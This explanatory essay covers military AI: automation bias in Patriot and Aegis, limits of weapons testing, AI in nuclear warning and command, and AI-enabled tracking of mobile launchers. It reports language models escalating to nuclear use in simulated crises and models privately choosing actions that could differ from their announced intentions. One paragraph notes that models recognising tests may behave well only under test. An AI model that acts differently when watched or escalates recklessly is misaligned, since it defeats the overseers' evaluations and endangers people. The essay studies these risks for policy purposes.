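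Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. CSET points out that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person confirmed the mistaken target. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. A general who asked for his help described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can entirely solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

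### Too little trust

After the second shooting, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the decision largely took Patriot out of the war. There were no more missiles to shoot down, but in a real missile attack such undue distrust, the opposite of automation bias, could have led to more deaths than the two accidents.

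The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, but uses it differently. Several sailors work on identifying each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. This approach has not prevented disaster either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. CSET treats this as a failure to interpret or trust a correct system. But distrust may have played little part, since the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and the crew may have misread their screens under stress.

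### An experiment in nine countries

Accidents cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew trusted the machine and was right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's.

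After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds under pressure, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. After answering, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. A control group received no advice.

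People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they had the chance. How readily they did so for an AI depended on their background in the technology, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People at the bottom of the index switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those at the top 16 per cent. The researchers interpret this to mean that complete beginners are wary, people who know something are overconfident, and experts are more discriminating.

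Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Describing the AI as extensively tested mainly affected people who already trusted AI, and it raised switching by about two percentage points, a modest effect for a military that hopes to build trust by announcing test results.

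Some of the advice was correct, so the switching rate mixes sensible reliance with automation bias. The sample also included few real experts. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the 16 per cent figure depends on a small group at one end of a fitted curve. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of task and have no special reason to approach it differently from the public. That is plausible for spotting aircraft but less so for advising a general.

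*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. People may stop checking a system after years of seeing it work, but they may check it more if they know how such systems fail. If so, showing officers a program's mistakes would be better than just giving them more hours with it.

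### Why better AI can raise risk before lowering it

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz extends this argument by distinguishing how effective a technology is from how effective people believe it to be. He argues that the gap between the two changes over time. At first, people overestimate the technology and are prone to automation bias. Then accidents and disappointments damage their confidence while the technology keeps improving, which produces a "trust gap" in which they rely on it less than they should. With enough experience, their beliefs roughly match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

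A better program can be more dangerous for a while if its users check it less carefully. Suppose a hypothetical early version makes 200 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Its users know it is poor, so they check everything and miss only one error in 20, which lets ten through. The next version makes only 50 errors in 1,000, but its users have relaxed and miss half of them, so 25 get through. That is more than twice as many as before, even though the program makes a quarter as many errors. A later version makes ten errors, and its users, who now understand its weaknesses, miss three of them. An armed force would probably also use the second version more often than the first, which would let still more errors through.

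Very slow progress in military AI could be fairly safe, because commanders would not use a poor system, and very fast progress might also be safe if it removed the faults quickly. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service while it still has serious faults. A trust gap, in which people distrust a system that works, also does harm. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders and repeaters, which probably hurt their army's performance. An officer who ignored a good program's finding that a missile warning was false would be making a similar mistake with far more at stake. Horowitz allows that slight distrust of a good warning system might still be useful as a safeguard.

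He describes the model as notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment. Calibration also requires a technology to stay the same long enough for people to learn how it behaves. Rifles more or less did, but a language model may change several times during one officer's posting, so an army could stay in the overconfident period for years, even as its programs improve.

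### What testing can show

Test and evaluation is meant to align users' expectations of a system with its actual performance before lives depend on it. Developers first check whether the system meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops then use it in realistic conditions to see whether it would be useful in combat. The watchdog group POGO emphasises this difference in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

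The number of trials limits what either kind of test can prove. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent shows that, after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30 such trials, the rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and few armed forces would fire that many expensive missiles in tests. Simulations are cheaper, but they cover only the situations their designers imagined.

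The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble war. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 kept turning up in later operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events went off script and crews met situations they had not trained for. These departures made the tests useful, because a test that keeps to its script may show mainly that the crew has memorised it.

Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. A software update can improve a system's average performance while introducing a new fault, and performance can also drift as conditions diverge from the training data. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, certification procedures designed for conventional weapons offer few standards for such problems. Testers could repeat every test after each update, but that would take a great deal of time and money.

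The newest language models present another difficulty, one that older missiles do not, because they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose a new version of a model breaks its instructions less often in trials than the old one, but also remarks more often that the situation looks like a test. It may be better behaved in general or only in tests, and the trial results alone cannot show which.

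Reformers disagree about when testing matters most. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract, because brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators can do little about later. Hawley's experience supports this diagnosis, but he thinks users of any newly automated system must also expect a period of debugging in the field, since its developers often fail to foresee the problems it will create. Early certification might well prevent a bad purchase, but the system would still need monitoring once in use.

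### American testing since 2025

The United States has cut back its independent check on weapons testing just as it is adopting AI more widely. Congress created that check, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees the armed services' tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

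In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he put the savings at $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts might speed things up but worried about losing an independent check.

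The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Members of the congressional armed services committees give more details in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They openly oppose the cuts but quote GAO's findings at length. The list had previously contained 265 programmes. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, though the number of people actually employed fell by less. Some of the remaining staff took on weapons outside their expertise, and for about two months they had trouble getting test data held by a contractor. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

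The formal rules have moved partly in the other direction, as the defence act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not consistently follow good practice, such as involving testers early, and made 13 recommendations. By August 2026, according to the lawmakers, the Pentagon had acted on none of them, and it had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

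None of this is specific to AI, and the services still test their own weapons. The effect on AI may come mostly through fast-track programmes for fielding new technology. In February 2026 only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the test office's list, and GAO raised the concern that the services might be using fast-track routes to avoid testing requirements. In its covering letter, GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes. Outsiders also now have less information to judge by. The AI Now Institute had already complained that military and commercial secrecy prevents independent assessment of military AI, and it regards the lack of public evidence as grounds for a moratorium.

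### Whether competition makes states careless

The usual explanation for poor testing is competition. Suppose two rivals are each developing a drone, and another year of tests would remove most of its faults. Each would prefer that both take the year. But neither can see how carefully the other is testing, and whichever fields its drone first may gain an advantage. If each suspects that the other will hurry, both hurry and end up with worse drones and no lead. Uncertainty about AI adds to the pressure. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who are unsure how much the technology will matter may overestimate it to avoid investing too little, and may even look for conflicts in which to test it.

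Horowitz replies that "militaries want their systems to work". A seriously flawed weapon offers little advantage, and commanders dislike anything they cannot control, especially when nuclear weapons are involved. He observes that doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI have been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

The evidence does not clearly favour either side. Hegseth justified cutting the test office partly by the need to field weapons faster, as the competitive argument would predict, but he also cited cost and duplication. The Patriot case fits neither argument well. No rival was rushing the US Army, and the Army wanted a system that worked. It had a written warning from 1992 about how the system might fail, but ignored the warning because it believed the system already worked.

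Militaries want weapons that work, so they have good reason to fix faults that appear often and hurt their own troops. This incentive protects much less against rare faults, which testers are unlikely to see, or faults that mainly harm another country. For example, a drone that strays across a border once in 10,000 flights would still perform very well by most of its owner's measures.

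## High-risk contexts: nuclear warning, command and decision advice

No military tasks require more reliable systems than those closest to a decision to use nuclear weapons. A drone that strays once in 10,000 flights is fairly good, but a missile warning system that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 days would do so about every 27 years, and any of those alarms might start a nuclear war.

### What makes a context high-risk

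A high-risk context is a military task in which an error, or another state's reaction to a system that works, could lead to catastrophe. Such reactions matter most when software searches for a rival's missiles and submarines. In nuclear warning and command, the main worry is error. Errors are most dangerous when the harm would be severe and irreversible, there is little time to catch them, and there are few past cases to learn from.

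Most military software has none of these features. If a stock-control program orders the wrong boots, the army can return them, and the program has thousands of earlier orders to learn from. An air defence battery such as Patriot falls in between. Its crew may have only a minute to decide and cannot take back a shot, but the damage is limited, and engineers can study earlier engagements and trials. A nuclear launch has all four features in an extreme form. No state can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from.

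Past cases of decisions to start a conventional war are also scarce. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War* that a war contains many decisions to use force but only one to begin it, usually against a new enemy. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the advice was good. If a program interprets troop movements as preparation for an attack and the government strikes first, nobody will ever know whether the attack was coming. Testing is difficult too. A company can try two versions of a screen on thousands of customers, but only a handful of people ever decide whether to go to war, and many of them leave office after a few years.

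### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, communication links, people and procedures that a state uses to warn, command and restrain its nuclear forces. States could use AI in almost every part of this network.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars pick up the missile later. Computers already do much of the detecting and tracking, while people interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. These checks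 could be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But comparison with known missiles works worst for a new type of missile, and an enemy who learned which features the software uses could try to imitate or avoid them.

Staff then combine the sensor data with other intelligence to judge what a launch means. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for software that would merge satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts might miss. Because the missile's flight time is fixed, any time saved here leaves more time for the decision. But a launch may be a test or a satellite on its way to orbit, and Agahi doubts that software would account for enough of the political context to tell a real threat from a harmless launch.

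Advisers next give the leader an assessment and a set of options. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A language model could summarise reports, predict the rival's reaction or draft the options. It might suggest a cautious response that tired officials had overlooked, or omit one. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial in Arms Control Today (2026), warns that commanders could receive AI-generated lists of options that neglect creative solutions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that AI could bury leaders in information during a crisis. Condensing that information carries a different risk, because the uncertainty may be the first thing removed. Users tend to want simplicity. Müller and colleagues cite American planning software from 2003 that offered a rich but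 complex way of stating a problem, which users avoided while repeatedly asking for a single simple one.

If the leader orders a launch, the network has to authenticate the order and carry it to the crews. AI can help defend the network against hackers, an area where the Pentagon is making progress, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). But security software can also raise false alarms, and blocking a genuine order to stand down would be very dangerous.

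A state could also automate the last step, execution. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that a first strike is less attractive if destroying the command network cannot prevent retaliation. In Schelling's terms, *h* falls, which should make a crisis more stable. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites, suggests that automated nuclear threats may also be more credible because people have less control over them. That reduced control would also give people less chance to stop a launch that began with a mistake.

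Some nuclear work is much less dangerous to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies possible gains in planning and in predictive maintenance, which means repairing parts before they fail. A wrong maintenance forecast could be serious, but an engineer would usually have time to notice it.

How far AI has already entered nuclear operations depends on what counts as a nuclear operation. Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) replies in effect that intelligence analysis itself brings AI into nuclear operations, because it shapes how leaders interpret a warning. Both can be right, since a program that no official would call part of NC3 could still affect what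 a president believes about an attack.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a warning system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that an attack is under way?

Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and nearly all of them would set off the alarm. There would also be about 1,000 false alarms. Only 100 of the 1,100 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would therefore be real. In symbols:

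P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09

The 99.9 per cent figure is the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack, but a leader needs to know the chance that there is an attack if the system raises an alarm. A leader with a few minutes to decide could easily confuse the two, particularly if the screen displayed only the larger number.

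The same calculation shows that AI would help more by reducing false alarms than by improving detection. Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would leave the probability that an alarm is real at 9 per cent, while cutting false alarms to one day in a million would raise it to 50 per cent. Adding a second, equally good sensor would help far more if its false alarms were independent of the first's. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, so a double alarm would almost certainly be real. If the same program interpreted both sensors, however, its faults would affect both, and the second alarm would add little evidence.

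Political tension also affects how likely an alarm is to seem real. If a leader thinks the chance of an attack today is one in 1,000, the same alarm from the same equipment implies a 99 per cent chance that the attack is real. An estimate of one in 1,000 may be reasonable in a severe crisis, but nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear attack, so the leader has to guess. If a program misinterpreted the rival's troop movements the day before, the leader could guess too high and then take a false alarm as confirmation.

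Even a 9 per cent chance of being attacked might be enough to cause a war. In Schelling's model, a state with very vulnerable forces (*h* = 0.9) did better to attack once it put that chance above 10 per cent. One alarm raises the estimate from one in a million to 9 per cent, just below that threshold. The comparison is loose, because the model concerns an attack that has not yet begun.

### Petrov's doubt

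On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported an American nuclear attack. *Out of the Loop Again* says that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, believed a computer error had caused the alarm and decided not to report it up the chain of command. He later told interviewers that the system showed only five missiles, whereas he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the system's satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

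Petrov drew on information that the alarm did not contain. He had a view of how a war would begin, and he knew something about the equipment's weaknesses. In effect, he did a rough version of the calculation above, and he also asked whether the evidence looked like an attack an enemy would actually make.

This is one case, famous because the officer was right, and it supports only limited conclusions. If the attack had been real, his hesitation would have used up some of the few minutes his superiors had. If he had passed the warning on, they might have doubted it too, so his decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war.

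Better software might have prevented the alarm by recognising reflected sunlight, but only if its designers had thought to include such reflections in its training. They could also have programmed in Petrov's rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, though an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it. People can sometimes recognise that a situation makes no sense even when nobody foresaw it, but they may stop using that ability when they rely on software. An officer who had watched a filter correctly dismiss hundreds of false alarms might hesitate to question the one it let through, which is an especially dangerous form of automation bias. That alarm would deserve more trust than alarms did before the filter, but perhaps only 50 per cent rather than 100.

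### Language models in simulated crises

No records exist of language models advising leaders in real nuclear crises, so researchers test them in simulated ones. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Each action had a score, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one.

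All the models escalated at first, and their later escalations followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that nuclear attacks were rare. The most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, so it is a poor guide to the products officers would use.

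Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Few of these studies compare models with humans.

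Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested ways to reduce escalation. They added fewer than 50 words asking the model to reflect privately on ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear actions. Making the model's output less random cut the score to 3.33. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their results also suggest that a user who wanted a tougher answer might get one just as easily. And since they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, the countries that escalated less may simply have conceded more.

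In Payne's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, picking from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

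The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on or near the battlefield. This may overstate how often weapons were used, because the total also includes threats of strategic attack, which rank above tactical use on the ladder. In one game Claude chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Gemini chose all-out war once, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice only by accident, when the program escalated choices that were already close to the top of the ladder.

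In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely reached the level of tactical nuclear use and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios in which they appeared, but a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave differently when time is short. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats also tended to fail, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

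The largest study is newer, and its results are less alarming. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation. They cast real countries as the decision-maker, asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

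The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

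### What a simulated choice shows about real advice

Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 2 per cent differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while the benchmark counted individual recommendations. An average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The experimental set-up probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Payne's models had an opponent to beat and territory to lose, and were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. In the benchmark, models were asked for a single recommendation and there was no winner.

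Playing a president is also a different task from advising one. A model playing a president may be continuing a story in which dramatic events are expected, and Payne suggests that Cold War writing in the training data, which often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, could influence it. A real adviser could ask for more information, consult allies or recommend a private message, but the benchmark offered none of these options. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" in a small sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, and the results apply only to the versions tested.

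These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often a real system would recommend a nuclear attack, but better evidence that its advice could depend on things that should not matter, such as a few added words or which run the officer happened to see. That finding recurs across models and experimental designs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. None of the experiments measures whether an official would follow the advice, which matters most in practice.

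### The promise of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step.

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements supporting some form of human control over nuclear use from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026. Russia told the 2026 NPT review conference that human judgement plays a decisive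 role in its nuclear forces. China stated in November 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that weapons must remain under human control. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would rule out a machine that launched missiles by itself but not one that warned the president of an attack. The American, British and French wording includes "informing" the decision, so it also covers the steps that produce the warning, but it does not specify what a person at those steps must do.

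Suppose one leader has four minutes, a screen that reads "attack confirmed" and three options written by a program. Another has fifteen minutes, separate reports from two sensors, the sensors' false alarm rates and an officer free to disagree. Both leaders make the decision themselves, so both fulfil the promise of human control, but only the second is in a position to question the warning, as Petrov did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or must rely on AI to keep up.

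The promise still has some value because it rules out the simplest way for a software fault to start a nuclear war and gives officials who oppose automation something to cite. But no state has explained how others could check that it is keeping its word. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus*, by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025), found that national positions remain unclear, as do terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. This objection is fair, though it may also suit Russia's interests. If the talks between the three powers reported in November 2026 produce a joint commitment, its value will depend largely on whether it covers warning and advice.

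Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that states either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or restrict it tightly, since the American promise does not mention AI advisers. This would close the largest gap. But a broad ban might also cover software that reduces false alarms. The line between filtering and advising is hard to draw, because removing a track from the screen amounts to advice that no missile is there.

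The UN General Assembly has tried to broaden the promise. Its December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although each had endorsed human control in some form.

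### The case for AI, and for fail-safe reviews

Refusing all AI in nuclear command would have its own dangers. As sensors produce more data, analysts may struggle to process it in time, and old software and tired people also make mistakes. *Out of the Loop Again* argues that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer false alarms would make a state less likely to retaliate against an attack that never happened. Detecting real attacks more reliably would also help, because a rival has more reason to strike if it thinks it can do so undetected.

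AI's effect on decision time is harder to judge. Agahi hopes that faster analysis will help officials under pressure, while Arms Control Today's editorial predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave them less time to think. The effect probably depends on what sets the pace. Faster software doesn't change a missile's flight time, so cutting the analysis from eight minutes to two gives the leader six more minutes to decide. In a fast conventional war, the enemy's software speeds up too, and each side may use the time it saves to act sooner. AI is therefore more likely to give leaders more time in missile warning than in the fighting that might precede a nuclear strike. Even in missile warning, the gain would disappear if commanders came to expect a decision as soon as the analysis was finished.

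A cautious state could use AI to check warnings without letting it raise the alert level. For example, a program might flag a possible sensor fault, but any report of an attack would still need confirmation from a sensor independent of the program. The program might still cast doubt on a real attack, but a state whose forces could survive an attack could withstand that error better than a false alarm. Arms Control Today's editorial proposes talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks on AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Abandoning those plans could help more than any software, because a leader who does not have to launch within minutes has time to discover a mistake.

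States can do much of this without an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of how to prevent the accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can adequately validate them. A useful review would trace every route by which a program's output could reach the leader, including through intelligence systems that nobody classes as nuclear. It would check whether supposedly separate warnings depend on the same software or data. It could also feed false warnings into exercises to see whether officers question them and whether their superiors let them.

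A state can carry out such a review on its own and benefit even if its rivals do nothing. This is an advantage because, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out, agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify. But the most important findings would probably be secret, so they would do little to reassure a rival. Reviews would also have to be frequent, since suppliers keep replacing their models.

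## High-risk contexts outside nuclear command: hidden forces, cyber operations and encounters at sea and in the air

A government that keeps AI out of its own nuclear command still has reason to fear a rival's military AI, which could make a nuclear launch more likely even if it has no role in advising on one. The rival's software might locate missiles and submarines that are supposed to survive an attack, or help hackers break into a network that carries both nuclear and ordinary military messages. Its uncrewed boats and aircraft might start a fight that neither government wanted.

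### How software could help disarm a rival

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or economy. For most of the nuclear age, a state could protect its weapons by putting some in hardened silos and hiding others. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, argue that both protections are weakening. The chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017.

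Silos do not move, so accurate missiles are enough to threaten them. A missile on a lorry is harder to attack, and the argument that AI endangers it depends on several premises. The attacker must have sensors that can see the launcher, and radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have all improved a great deal. The attacker must then recognise the launcher in the data and follow it as it moves, which is where AI matters most. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest. China parades its launchers in public, which supplies pictures for training software. A weapon must also arrive before the launcher has driven away. If all this works against nearly every launcher at about the same time, the victim has little left to retaliate with, and in a crisis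 it may feel that it has to fire first.

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, accepts most of this. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she argues that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of very large amounts of data, are making retaliatory forces, including submarines, vulnerable.

Speed remains a problem even with better software, because the launcher can keep moving after the last sighting. At 30 km/h it could be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes, an area of about 79 km², and anywhere within 15 km after half an hour, an area nine times as large. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a model from the research institute RAND that accounts for this movement. In the model, even with a flight time of only ten minutes, covering one launcher takes three of the larger American submarine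 warheads or five of the smaller ones. An attack on 200 launchers would therefore use 600 to 1,000 of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side for all purposes.

An attacker firing accurate cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away. But the attacker would have to station the missiles close to the launchers, where the rival would probably notice them, and would have only minutes in which to strike. Both sides would then be under pressure to act at once. Geist and Lohn see some hope in this, because states could agree to keep such weapons out of range and could verify compliance.

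### Two hundred launchers

Suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average 200(1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

An attacker faces 200 launchers, in this example, and has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one. If p is 90 per cent, twenty launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is less than one in a billion. If p is 99 per cent, two survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a p of about 99.65 per cent. Since it has to find, follow and hit each launcher, each of those steps would have to work nearly 99.9 per cent of the time.

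Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one missile, and a defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. If p is 99 per cent, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 13 to 67 per cent. If p is 90 per cent, that chance is still below 2 per cent. A defence that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore look threatening when combined with good tracking, which is one reason Russia and China object to American missile defences.

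The calculation assumes that the 200 attacks are independent, but they would not be. The attacker would probably use the same software to look for every launcher, so whatever caused it to miss one could cause it to miss them all. The table compares separate failures with shared ones. In the last three rows, each launcher has the same 99 per cent chance of being destroyed.

| How the attack can fail | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
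|---|---|---|
| Each launcher escapes separately, 10% of the time | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Each launcher escapes separately, 1% of the time | 2 | 13% |
| A shared fault, with a 2% chance of occurring, cuts success to 60% everywhere; otherwise a few launchers escape separately | 2 | 65% |
| A shared fault, with a 1% chance of occurring, makes the whole attack fail; otherwise it succeeds completely | 2 | 99% |

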